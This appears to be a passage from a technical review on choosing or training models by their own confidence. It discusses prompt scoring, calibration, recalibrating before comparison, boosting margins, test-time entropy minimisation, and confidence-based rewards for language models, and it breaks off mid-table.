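As in a search for one model, the worse model's extra overconfidence must be smaller than the difference in accuracy, but now within each group of inputs. This condition is easier to meet when the models have different strengths. On Waterbirds, the standard and JTT classifiers differ in accuracy by 3.5 points on average over the test sets, but by almost 11 points on birds with an unusual background. If the worse model were overconfident by 5 points more than the better one, the ranking by average confidence would be reversed, but the ranking on those birds would not.

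Choosing the most confident of two or three models favors a large calibration gap much less strongly than a long search does, and the candidates are less likely to include a collapsed model. In the normal model, the most confident of two candidates is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the most confident of three is 0.85 above it, compared with 2.51 for 100 candidates.

Nobody had trained or selected these models for confidence either. Dietrich and colleagues' selectors are the same kind of model trained on the same problems, so their probabilities were probably on similar scales even without calibration. Chen and colleagues' classifiers were trained by different methods, and calibration made their probabilities more comparable. A system that keeps adding models to its pool gradually loses these advantages, since one model with inflated confidence can be chosen for inputs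 that would otherwise go to any of the others.

### Prompts with misleadingly high scores

A prompt can turn a finished language or vision-language model into a classifier, and each wording of the prompt gives a different classifier. Trying another prompt requires no training, so a search can easily build a pool of hundreds of prompts and rank them by the model's confidence.

Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, scored prompts by confidence for models that match images with captions. The program inserts each class name into a template, such as "a photo of a {}", and the class whose caption best matches the image has the largest logit. For each of 247 templates, they averaged the largest logit over all the images. Because this score uses raw logits instead of probabilities, it measures how well the best caption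 fits, regardless of how well the others fit.

On ImageNet, the top-scoring templates included "a example of a person practicing {}", which makes little sense for a data set of mostly objects and animals. Allingham and colleagues give two explanations. Words that are common in the training captions, such as "person", tend to produce large logits on any image. The test images may also contain people in the background, so the template matches something unrelated to the classes.

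Their correction subtracts a template's typical logits from its logits on each image. They estimate the typical values from 20,000 random web images and the test images. A template then scores highly only if its logits on an image are larger than usual. They also apply a softmax to the scores, so that the highest-scoring templates count for much more in a weighted average. The table shows average accuracy over all their test sets for one model, CLIP ViT-B/16.

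| Weights on the 247 templates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal | 66.06% |
| Corrected scores, no softmax | 66.18% |
| Uncorrected scores, with softmax | 66.9% |
| Corrected scores, with softmax | 67.44% |

The correction added about half a point once the softmax was in place. Templates written by hand for each task with the help of labelled data reached 67.29%, slightly less than the automatic method reached without labels. A variant that drops low-scoring templates reached 67.73%, but Allingham and colleagues chose its threshold by comparing accuracies, which requires labels. They found no significant relation between the average score on a data set and how well the method did there.

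### Choosing the least confident prompts

Low confidence is sometimes the better guide. A prompt for a language model often includes a few solved examples, and their order can affect the answers. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3, both now old. Some orders classified the sentiment of film reviews with over 85% accuracy, while others had accuracy close to chance. Most of the bad orders made the model give nearly every input the same label.

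Lu and colleagues chose an order without more labelled data by having the model write new unlabelled examples and scoring its predictions on them in two ways. Local entropy is the average entropy of the individual predictions, so a high value means low confidence. Global entropy is calculated from the share of inputs that receive each label, so a high value means varied answers. For each score, they kept the four orders with the highest entropy, whereas the entropy criterion for checkpoints keeps the lowest.

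Compared with the average order, global entropy improved results by 13% in relative terms and local entropy by 9.6%. With the largest GPT-2 model, average accuracy on film reviews rose from 66.8% to 81.8% with global entropy and to 76.7% with local entropy. The largest GPT-3 model already averaged 93.9% on this task, and neither score improved on that.

These results are consistent with the successes of low entropy in choosing checkpoints, because whether low or high entropy indicates a better candidate depends on how the bad candidates fail. Low entropy is a good sign if they spread their probability over many classes, and high entropy is a good sign if they collapse to one label. A weakness of local entropy is that a prompt that gives every class equal probability on every input would get the best possible score. Global entropy detects collapse more directly but, like the nuclear norm,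 favours equal use of the labels. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that the order of examples still affects accuracy and that orders which work well in general are hard to find.

### Averaging prompts instead of choosing one

A system can also average the probabilities from several prompts instead of choosing one prompt. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested this with seven vision-language models on two benchmarks of safe and unsafe content. They asked each model to label every input using 15 prompts that worded the same task differently, and recorded the probability it gave to "unsafe".

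The wording of the prompt had a large effect on the probabilities. For a single input, their standard deviation across prompts averaged 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and benchmark. The prompts also made the models overconfident. For the prompt with the median log loss, mean confidence exceeded accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 points.

The simple average had a lower log loss than the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, even though Weng and colleagues used the test labels to find that prompt. It had a lower ECE in 10 of the 14. Part of the gain is guaranteed, because the log loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average log loss of the individual predictions. The average is not guaranteed to beat the best prompt, however. If three prompts give the true label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, their log losses average 1.61, but their mean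 probability of 0.60 has a log loss of only 0.51, because averaging reduces the effect of the one confident mistake.

Averaging improved the probabilities more than it improved the ability to tell safe from unsafe inputs. Weng and colleagues measured that ability with AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe input gets a higher score than a random safe one. The average had a higher AUROC than the median prompt in only 9 of the 14 combinations.

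They also tested whether to give more confident prompts more weight. Of 13 ways to merge the prompts' predictions without labels, the simple average had the lowest log loss in 12 combinations. An average that gives low-entropy predictions more weight was never the best, though it ranked second overall. Averaging logits instead of probabilities did much worse, ranking 9.8 out of 13 on average. Logits have no upper limit, so one extremely confident prompt can outweigh many moderate ones.

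With labelled examples, a single prompt can be competitive again. Weng and colleagues tried every combination of prompt and calibration method on labelled training data from one benchmark, kept the best combination, and tested it on both benchmarks. The table shows log loss averaged over the seven models.

| Method | Queries per input | Same benchmark | Other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 15 | 0.624 | 0.743 |
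| One calibrated prompt | 1 | 0.546 | 0.680 |
| Calibrated average | 15 | 0.566 | 0.651 |

The single prompt beat the calibrated average for all seven models on the same benchmark, but the calibrated average did better for six of the seven on the other benchmark. Averaging is therefore a reasonable precaution when the new data may differ from the labelled data. Using all 15 prompts is not necessary, since a typical set of three gave 60% of the full reduction in log loss.

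Calibrating prompts before comparing them, rather than after, can change which one is chosen. When Weng and colleagues chose a prompt by log loss before calibrating, the winning prompts for two of the models had AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.37 on the training data, which is worse than chance. These prompts made more mistakes than a typical prompt, but were less confident in them. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, but when the candidates are badly overconfident, it can still rank a cautious prompt above an informative one. Calibrating every prompt before the comparison largely removes this advantage, as it did for models A and B.

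### Routing between a small and a large model

A search can also use a small model's confidence to decide when its answer is good enough. Ray, Brahma and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AdaptEvolve*, an evolutionary search for computer programs. A language model with 4 billion parameters writes a candidate program, and a router uses the model's confidence to decide whether to continue with that program or call a model with 32 billion parameters. The larger model costs eight times as much per call.

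A pilot test on 50 programming problems compared three routers. The first combined several measures of the small model's confidence into a single number and applied a threshold. The second chose at random, and the third was a small decision tree trained on 50 labelled cases.

| Router | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Small model only | 62.15% |
| Confidence threshold | 70.07% |
| Random choice | 72.23% |
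| Decision tree | 74.12% |
| Large model only | 76.20% |

The threshold did no better than choosing at random. With 50 problems, a two-point difference is about one problem, so the test is too small to show that the threshold was actually worse. Ray and colleagues also do not say whether they trained and tested the decision tree on separate problems.

The confidence measures did contain useful information. One of them, the lowest average confidence in any stretch of the program, had a mean of 7.98 for solved problems and 5.86 for unsolved ones. But the standard deviations were 2.57 and 1.54, so the two groups overlap considerably and any single cut-off misclassifies many cases. Ray and colleagues argue that combinations of measures matter, for example when confidence is high on average but low near the end of the program. A decision tree can learn such patterns from labelled cases, unlike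 a threshold on a single combined score.

The full test on 880 problems gives stronger evidence. The decision tree solved 71.2%, compared with 67.5% for random routing with the same share of calls to the large model. A version that kept learning during the search solved 73.6%, close to the large model's 75.2% at about two thirds of the cost. Ray and colleagues attribute the further gain to the remaining cases getting harder as the search progresses, which makes a rule fitted at the start outdated.

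This system uses confidence only to choose which model writes the next program. It still scores every program by running it on test cases, so high confidence does not raise a wrong program's score.

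## Searches that have labels and still reward confidence

A search with labels can measure accuracy directly, so its designers have less reason to reward confidence. Some still do, to separate candidates with equal accuracy or to favour decisive predictions. The accuracy score penalises collapsed models, but the confidence term can still favour overconfident ones, especially when candidates are scored on the data they were trained on.

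### A genetic algorithm for colorectal-cancer biomarkers

In *Biomarker CD46 Detection in Colorectal Cancer Data based on Wavelet Feature Extraction* (2013), Liu, Aickelin and colleagues looked for tumour proteins that predict how long a patient will survive. They used 115 protein markers to compare 59 patients who had died within 30 months with 31 who were alive after more than 70 months. A genetic algorithm chose small subsets of features derived from these markers. For each subset, a Bayes classifier fitted a normal distribution to each group and predicted which group each patient belonged to.

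The algorithm minimises the following fitness:

fitness = error rate + (1 − mean confidence)

In the notation of the theory section, the error rate is 1 − A and mean confidence is A + G, so the fitness equals 2 − 2A − G. One point more overconfidence therefore improves the fitness as much as half a point more accuracy. The fitness is the weighted sum from the first section with w = 1.

Three invented subsets show the effect. Each has 90 patients, and the classifier has the same confidence on all of them.

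| Subset | Mistakes | Error rate | Mean confidence | Calibration gap | Fitness (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.200 | 0.92 | +0.12 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.244 | 0.97 | +0.21 | 0.274 |

Subsets 1 and 2 lead to the same number of mistakes, but the search ranks subset 1 below subset 2, which is overconfident by 12 points. It ranks subset 3 above both, although subset 3 leads to four more mistakes.

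Liu and colleagues justify the confidence term as a way to choose between two subsets with the same error rate, but a much smaller weight would be enough for that. With two classes, mean confidence lies between 0.5 and 1, so the term can change the score by at most w/2, while one extra mistake among 90 patients changes it by 1/90. Any w below 0.022 would therefore affect only ties. Even with a weight that small, the search would choose subset 2 over subset 1.

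To save computation, the search measured both error and confidence on the patients used to fit the classifier. There are about 153 million ways to choose five features from 115, and some of them will separate 90 patients well by chance. A classifier that uses one of these subsets has low error and high confidence on those patients, so the confidence term adds to the reward for overfitting.

The chosen subsets had an accuracy of 76.1% to 78.6% in five-fold cross-validation, which fits the classifier to four fifths of the patients and tests it on the rest, five times. These figures are probably too high, because the search had already used all 90 patients to choose the features. Always predicting death would be right for 66% of the patients. Ranking the features with a t-test instead of using a genetic algorithm gave 77.3% with 11 features, so the search seems to have found smaller subsets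 (five to seven features) but not clearly better ones. The experiments do not include a search by error rate alone, so we cannot tell whether the confidence term helped.

Liu and colleagues wanted a list of markers rather than a classifier for clinical use, so overconfidence matters here mainly because it influenced which markers the search picked. Their main finding was that patients with high levels of the protein CD46 survived for less time (38.3 months on average, compared with 55.3). The difference was significant when the analysis included only those surviving patients followed for more than 70 months, alongside those who had died, but not when it included everyone alive after more than 40 months.

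### Rewarding predictions above a threshold

*Evolutionary Optimization of High-Coverage Budgeted Classifiers* (Hamilton and Fulp, 2021) uses an evolutionary search to design classifiers that gather information in stages. Such a classifier might start with a patient's age and add a blood test only if its confidence is below a threshold. If its confidence is still too low after the last stage, it gives no answer. The search selects the features to collect at each stage.

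The search's fitness combines three quantities between 0 and 1. Coverage, g₁, is the share of inputs on which confidence reaches the threshold, g₂ is accuracy on those inputs, and g₃ is higher when collecting the features costs less. The search first ranks candidates by whether others match or beat them on all three and beat them on at least one. Within a rank, it prefers the candidate with the largest √(g₁² + g₂² + g₃²).

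Coverage is a more limited reward than mean confidence because it increases only when a prediction's confidence crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, raising the confidence from 0.60 to 0.77 increases coverage, but raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 does not. Suppose a calibrated classifier has a confidence of 0.9 on 40 inputs and 0.6 on another 60, and is right on 36 in each group. Its coverage is 0.40 and its accuracy on the answered inputs is 0.90. Tripling its logits raises the 0.6 to 0.77, so it answers every input and its accuracy falls to 0.72. That is below the threshold, yet g₁² + g₂² rises from 0.97 to 1.52. An overconfident early stage also saves money by stopping sooner, which raises g₃.

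Hamilton and Fulp acknowledge that poor calibration makes the threshold hard to interpret. They used logistic regression, which they consider well calibrated, at every stage, and the search could change only the order and grouping of the features. On all four data sets, accuracy on the answered test inputs was above the threshold. On a diabetes data set, for example, it was 70.1% with a threshold of 65%. The classifiers answered 93.4% of inputs on average.

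Accuracy above the threshold is a modest standard. Accepted predictions can have any confidence from the threshold to 1, so a method with 70.1% accuracy could still be considerably overconfident. GreedyMiser, a competing method, failed even this standard. On artificial data with three classes and a threshold of 65%, it had high coverage and very low cost but was right on only 44.2% of the inputs it answered, so its calibration gap on those inputs was at least 20.8 points. Coverage and cost can be measured without labels, and the failure showed only in the accuracy term.

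### Scoring features by changes in probability

Some searches score each feature by how much the classifier's probabilities change when that feature is removed. This is more sensitive than counting mistakes, since removing one feature of many often changes no predictions. In *Feature Selection via Probabilistic Outputs*, Arnosti and Danyluk (2012) compared two such scores for problems with two classes. The first, proposed by Shen and colleagues in 2008, averages the absolute change in probability and ignores the labels. The second, their own, counts a change as positive if the feature moves the probability towards the right class and as negative if the feature moves it towards the wrong one.

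The scores can disagree even when the classifier uses the true probabilities. Arnosti and Danyluk give an example with two yes-or-no features, and the last row below follows from its probabilities.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score without labels | 0.150 | 0.109 |
| Score with labels | 0.050 | 0.077 |
| Accuracy lost by dropping the feature | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |

Feature 1 changes the class probabilities of most inputs. For about 45% of them, it lowers the probability of one class from 0.66 to 0.495. This changes which class is more likely, but accuracy hardly improves because the two classes are now almost equally likely. Feature 2 matters for only one input in eleven, but it determines the class of those inputs with certainty. The score without labels ranks feature 1 higher, even though it improves accuracy much less.

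The score without labels nevertheless did better in a test on real data. Arnosti and Danyluk added three meaningless features to nine measurements of breast tumours. At every sample size of 30 or more training examples, this score ranked all three among the bottom four features in all 20 runs. With 100 examples, the score with labels ranked a meaningless feature as high as fifth in two of the 20 runs. The classifier made only 24 mistakes on 699 tumours, so large changes in its probabilities were probably almost always in the right direction, and the labels may have added mostly random variation. Arnosti and Danyluk expected the score with labels to be more reliable when the classifier's assumptions are wrong, but did not test this.

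Their own score is not proper, even though it uses labels. They prove that it ranks features exactly as absolute loss does. Absolute loss is one minus the average probability assigned to the true class, and it rewards exaggerated probabilities.

### Larger margins and worse test error

In one example from boosting, a search rewarded confidence only when the prediction was correct and still got worse results. AdaBoost, the standard boosting algorithm, builds a classifier in rounds. Each round adds a simple classifier, often a small decision tree, and then gives more weight to the training examples it got wrong. The final prediction is a weighted vote of these simple classifiers.

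In boosting, the margin of a training example is the share of the vote for the right class minus the share for the wrong one. If 80% of the vote goes to the right class, the margin is 0.6. Unlike the margin between the top two classes, it is negative when the prediction is wrong. In 1998, Schapire and colleagues proved that, for any positive θ, test error is with high probability at most the share of training examples with margins of θ or less, plus a term that grows with √(d/m)/θ. Here m is the number of training examples and d measures the complexity of the simple classifiers that vote. The result suggested that AdaBoost works well because it produces large margins.

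Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, concluded from experiments that this explanation was incomplete. He had designed an algorithm, arc-gv, to make the smallest margin as large as possible. AdaBoost gives each tree a voting weight of

α = ½ ln((1 + γ)/(1 − γ))

where γ is the weighted share of examples the tree gets right minus the share it gets wrong. Arc-gv subtracts the same expression with the current smallest margin in place of γ. It produced larger margins than AdaBoost but usually had a higher test error.

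In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the experiments with 500 rounds and trees of exactly 16 leaves. The table gives averages over ten random splits of each data set.

| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, arc-gv | Smallest margin, AdaBoost | Smallest margin, arc-gv | Tree depth, AdaBoost | Tree depth, arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
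| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA sequences) | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Arc-gv had larger margins and more errors on every data set. The comparison is most reliable on the digits, where each split has 5,000 test examples, compared with 69 for breast cancer and 36 for ionosphere. On the digits 1 and 7, arc-gv made about 40 more mistakes per 5,000 test examples.

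Reyzin and Schapire attribute the difference to tree depth. Both algorithms used trees with 16 leaves, but arc-gv's were deeper. A deeper tree can apply a longer series of splits to a few examples, which makes overfitting easier. In line with this, the gap between test and training error for individual trees was larger with arc-gv on all five data sets. On breast cancer, it was 4.1 percentage points with arc-gv and 3.5 with AdaBoost. The individual arc-gv trees had a lower test error than AdaBoost's (10.4% against 13.2%), but they performed worse when combined.

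Reyzin and Schapire then used trees with only one question, so the trees could not differ in depth. Arc-gv's average margin was now lower than AdaBoost's on all five data sets, and its test error was higher on four. This is consistent with the margin theory but does not test it directly, because they never found simple classifiers of fixed complexity with which arc-gv had larger margins overall. They therefore could not check whether larger margins would then reduce errors.

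A model search can have the same problem if it rewards confidence on its training examples. More flexible candidates can be confident and correct on those examples without doing better on new ones, so the search needs to score candidates on held-out data.

### Using a proper score instead

Log loss and the Brier score separate candidates with the same number of mistakes and reward confident predictions that are correct, which is what designers usually want from a confidence term. The next table gives both scores for the three invented subsets and for a fourth, which leads to only 12 mistakes but a confidence of 0.99 on every patient. The last column gives the log loss after temperature scaling. For simplicity, the 90 patients are now held out.

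| Subset | Mistakes | Confidence | Brier score | Log loss | Log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.92 | 0.174 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.97 | 0.231 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.99 | 0.131 | 0.62 | 0.39 |

Log loss and the Brier score both rank subset 1 above subsets 2 and 3, correcting the genetic algorithm's mistake. But log loss also ranks subset 1 above subset 4, even though subset 4 leads to a third fewer errors. It similarly favoured cautious prompts in Weng and colleagues' test. The Brier score limits the penalty for a single mistake and ranks subset 4 first.

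Choosing subset 1 by log loss is reasonable if the system will use the classifier's probabilities unchanged. But if an engineer can recalibrate the selected classifier later, this choice gives up accuracy to avoid a fault that is easy to fix.

### Recalibrating before comparing

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, developed a method for this situation. They start from a known result that splits the expected value of a proper loss into two parts:

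loss = calibration error + refinement error

They prove that refinement error is the lowest loss possible from replacing each of the classifier's outputs with a better one, without looking at the input again. Calibration error is the part of the loss that the best replacement removes. In the table, subset 4's log loss of 0.62 consists of 0.23 calibration error and 0.39 refinement error. Subsets 1 and 2 have the same refinement error because they differ only in how confident the classifier is.

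The best possible replacement is unknown, and trying every possible one on a limited validation set would overfit badly. Berta and colleagues therefore use temperature scaling, which has only one parameter to fit. The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit a temperature to each candidate on held-out labelled data.
2. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss after scaling.
3. Use that candidate with its fitted temperature.

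They developed the method mainly for early stopping, where the candidates are checkpoints from one training run. When they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, calibration error and refinement error reached their lowest points at different times. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was a compromise that minimized neither. Their explanation is that the overconfidence Guo and colleagues described can set in while the network is still getting better at telling the classes apart. Stopping at the lowest raw log loss then ends training too early.

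Berta and colleagues study a simple model with two normally distributed classes of equal size, and describe a linear classifier by two numbers. Its confidence level is the length of its weight vector, on a scale set by the spread of the data. Its expertise level, a, measures how closely the direction of that vector matches the ideal one. The error rate is Φ(−a/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so an expertise level of 2 gives an error rate of 15.9% at any confidence level. The classifier is calibrated when the two levels are equal. Temperature scaling changes only the confidence level, so it can remove all of the calibration error without changing the refinement error.

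Berta and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets with two network designs, training each combination ten times. Temperature scaling after ordinary early stopping reduced test log loss, and choosing the checkpoint by its loss after scaling generally reduced test log loss further. Stopping by validation accuracy gave less consistent results. For people who do not want to fit a temperature at every checkpoint, they suggest the Brier score, which is less sensitive than log loss to changes in calibration.

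A second test was closer to an automated search. For each of three kinds of model, it compared 30 random combinations of settings on 196 tabular data sets and kept the one with the best validation score. On most of the 65 data sets with at least 10,000 examples, selecting by loss after temperature scaling gave a lower test log loss than selecting by raw log loss, and it often gave better accuracy too. On small or easy data sets, the results were too noisy to favour one method clearly.

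The method can remove only the errors that recalibration can correct. Scaling with a single temperature works well for many neural networks, but Berta and colleagues caution that it may be less effective for other models. For problems with two classes, they suggest isotonic regression, which can change the probabilities in any way that preserves their order. It can correct more kinds of error than temperature scaling but overfits more easily.

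### Rankings that reverse

Processing models after training can reverse the ranking of two candidates. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) compares choosing a training epoch (one pass through the data) by results before this processing with choosing it by results afterwards. The table shows the test loss of the chosen epochs on versions of CIFAR-10 with noisy labels and CIFAR-100 with clean labels.

| Data | Chosen by results | Epoch | Loss before processing | Loss after processing |
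|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noisy labels (set 2) | before processing | 10 | 1.040 | 0.931 |
| | after processing | 30 | 1.189 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-10, noisy labels (set 3) | before processing | 9 | 1.005 | 0.910 |
| | after processing | 32 | 1.179 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100, clean labels | before processing | 33 | 1.011 | 0.669 |
| | after processing | 100 | 1.040 | 0.606 |

In all three cases, the epoch that looked worse before processing had the lower loss afterwards. It was also much later, as Berta and colleagues' account would predict. When epochs were chosen by error rate instead of loss, processing first also gave better results on the noisy data, lowering the final error from 25.44% to 24.12% on set 2 and from 24.86% to 23.44% on set 3. On the clean data, the error rose slightly, from 19.36% to 19.52%.

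The processing must have included more than temperature scaling, because it lowered the error rates by several points. In either case, a designer can rank the leading candidates before and after the processing that the finished system will use, and use the second ranking if the two differ.

### Searching for calibration directly

A search can also include calibration in its score. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Calibrating a Deep Neural Network with Its Predecessors*, minimised validation error + λ × ECE, where λ sets the weight on calibration. They noticed that different parts of a network overfit at different times, so each candidate network combines parts saved at different points in one training run.

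For a 50-layer network with five parts, they saved the weights at 50 points, which gives 50⁵ = 312.5 million combinations. They briefly retrained 100 random combinations, measured the error and ECE of each, and trained a small network to predict both from the combination. For another 100 steps, they used this predictor to guide which combination to retrain and measure next. The whole search took 3.7 hours on one GPU. The table gives results for CIFAR-10.

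| Selection method | Error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping by log loss | 6.58% | 2.32% | 0.56% |
| Early stopping by error | 4.89% | 4.03% | 1.42% |
| Early stopping by ECE | 16.92% | 1.71% | 1.09% |
| Random combinations | 5.04% | 1.13% | 0.84% |
| Combinations searched by log loss | 5.43% | 1.10% | 0.37% |
| Combinations searched by error + 25 × ECE | 5.10% | 0.75% | 0.37% |
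| Combinations searched by error + 50 × ECE | 5.25% | 0.58% | 0.58% |

Selecting by ECE alone gave a model with more than three times the error of the most accurate one. Combining parts from different times greatly reduced calibration error, even when done at random, and including ECE in the score reduced it further. After temperature scaling, however, searching by log loss gave the same ECE as the best search that rewarded calibration directly.

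The search results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Tao and colleagues reported the combinations with the lowest loss on the test set. Selecting by test loss may also have kept the error rates low. With a λ of 50, one point of ECE counts as much as 50 points of error, so the score alone does little to prevent accuracy from falling.

### The cost in labels

All these safeguards need labelled examples that the candidates have not trained on, and a long search can overfit those examples too. Berta and colleagues used 16% of each tabular data set for validation, which is 160 examples for a data set of 1,000. If 30 candidates all have a true accuracy of 80%, each accuracy measured on 160 examples has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 30 would appear 6.5 points more accurate than it is. With 1,600 validation examples, this overestimate falls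 to 2.0 points. It is usually smaller when all candidates share the same examples, but the calculation helps explain why the results on small data sets were noisy.

Fitting one temperature per candidate adds little to this problem. Berta and colleagues used the same validation set to stop training, choose settings and fit the temperature, and kept a separate 20% of the data for the final test. Fitting the temperature also takes little extra computation. They wrote a faster fitting routine, and its test loss was equal to or lower than that of several others, including the one in AutoGluon, a program that automates building and choosing models.

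A separate validation set may not be practical for a study as small as the one on colorectal cancer. Holding out a fifth of the 90 patients would leave 18 for comparing subsets, with a standard error of about 9 points at 80% accuracy. Five-fold cross-validation within the search would test on every patient once, reducing the standard error to about 4 points. It would require fitting the classifier five times for each subset, but Liu and colleagues chose a Bayes classifier partly because it runs quickly. An unbiased estimate of the selected subset's accuracy would still require patients not used in the search.

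## Experiments that train a model on its own confidence

Training a model on its own confidence is a stronger test of confidence as an objective than searching among finished models. A search can only pick from existing candidates, while training can produce a model more confident than any of them.

Suppose a two-class classifier's logits for an image differ by d = 1, which gives a confidence p of 0.73. The slope of entropy with respect to d is −d × p × (1 − p), so a step that lowers entropy always moves d further from zero. With a step size of 1, ten steps raise the confidence to 0.95, and further steps bring it closer to 1.

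If training could adjust d separately for each image, no prediction would change, so accuracy would stay the same. But a real network uses the same parameters for every image, so a step that raises confidence on one image also changes the logits of others, and some predictions flip. These flips can raise or lower accuracy.

### Tent and image classifiers

Tent, a method from 2020, adapts a trained image classifier to a new kind of data, such as photographs blurred by motion. It passes unlabelled images through the network, computes the entropy of the predictions, changes the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) points out that most methods of this kind leave the network's final layer unchanged. Training therefore cannot lower entropy just by scaling up that layer's weights, though the logits can still grow if earlier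 layers produce larger features.

Tent reports that classifiers are more often right when their predictions have low entropy. Later methods gave low-entropy images more weight or skipped high-entropy ones. The implied explanation for why this training works is that learning from the images it already gets right helps the model classify the others.

Press and colleagues tested whether adaptation improves accuracy by reinforcing answers that are already correct. They took ImageNet photographs with added noise, set some aside for testing, and adapted the classifier to the rest for 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the test images rose by 12.38% with all the training images, by 10.50% without those the original model had classified correctly, and by 7.88% without those whose true class was among the model's top ten guesses. The correctly classified images made up 45% of the data and had an average entropy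 of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set, so the remaining images averaged about 3.65. Most of the benefit therefore does not depend on reinforcing correct answers.

Their own explanation concerns embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes for each image before its final layer. They adapted a 50-layer network to three collections of distorted images for up to 50,000 steps. They measured how tightly the embeddings clustered and how far the clusters were from each class's average embedding in the original training data. The embeddings clustered more tightly in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. The clusters stayed near the training averages while accuracy rose, then drifted away as it fell. In this second phase, accuracy tended to fall more when the clusters drifted further (a correlation of −0.79).

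Lower entropy therefore does not show when to stop training, since predictions can become more confident in both phases. The number of steps before accuracy peaked also varied between data sets. Measuring the drift would help, but it requires the original training data, which users of methods like Tent often do not have.

Press and colleagues instead count how many predictions flip during adaptation, giving more weight to flips on images where the model was initially confident. Many flips suggest that the images were poorly clustered to begin with, and therefore that the original accuracy was low. They fitted a curve from weighted flips to accuracy using labelled images, then applied it to 23 other data sets:

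| Way of estimating accuracy without labels | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 26.02 |
| ATC (the threshold method of Garg and colleagues) | 11.81 |
| Weighted flips | 5.75 |

On a set of deliberately obscured images, average confidence overestimated accuracy by 99.9 percentage points, so the model must have been almost fully confident and almost always wrong. The estimate from weighted flips was off by 4.6 points on the same images. The same curve also worked for several other network designs without refitting, which makes flips a plausible score for comparing candidates. However, the study did not use flips to choose a model, and each candidate would need its own adaptation run.

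### Confidence as a reward for language models

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and receives a numerical reward for each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more likely.

For mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 if the final answer matches a stored correct answer and 0 otherwise. A confidence reward does not need the stored answer. To generate each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The model is in effect a classifier that runs hundreds of times per response, so the reward can average its confidence over the whole text.

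Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used low average entropy over the tokens as the only reward. Models often lose marks for writing the final answer in the wrong format, so the experiments include a control that rewards only correct formatting. These are the accuracies for one model with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Problems | Before training | Format reward | Confidence reward |
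|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC (high-school competition) | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2024 (harder competition) | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

Across six models and these five sets of problems, the confidence reward beat the format reward in 25 of 30 comparisons. But on every set except GSM8K, the models were tested on the same problems they had trained on, although they trained without seeing the answers. On GSM8K, which has separate test problems, the confidence reward beat the format reward by 9.9 points for Mistral, while the difference for the other five models ranged from −0.7 to +1.0 points. Several of these five already scored above 85% and had little room to improve, but the evidence for gains on new problems is still much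 weaker than it appears from the table.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also gave the Qwen model random rewards. Its average accuracy over the five sets rose from 50.2% to 52.8%, the same as with the format reward. The confidence reward raised it to 57.7%, so a reward containing no information produced about a third of that improvement.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a different measure, which they call self-certainty. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the self-certainty of one prediction is

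−(1/V) Σⱼ ln(V × pⱼ)

and the score of a response is the average over its tokens. It is zero when all tokens are equally likely, and it rises when the model gives very low probabilities to most of them. Their method, Intuitor, samples seven responses to a problem, subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score, and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes the responses with above-average scores more likely.

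The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 7,500 mathematics problems. The last two columns are programming tests, which the training problems did not cover.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench (writing code) | CRUXEval (reasoning about code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Correct answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
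| Agreement with the most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

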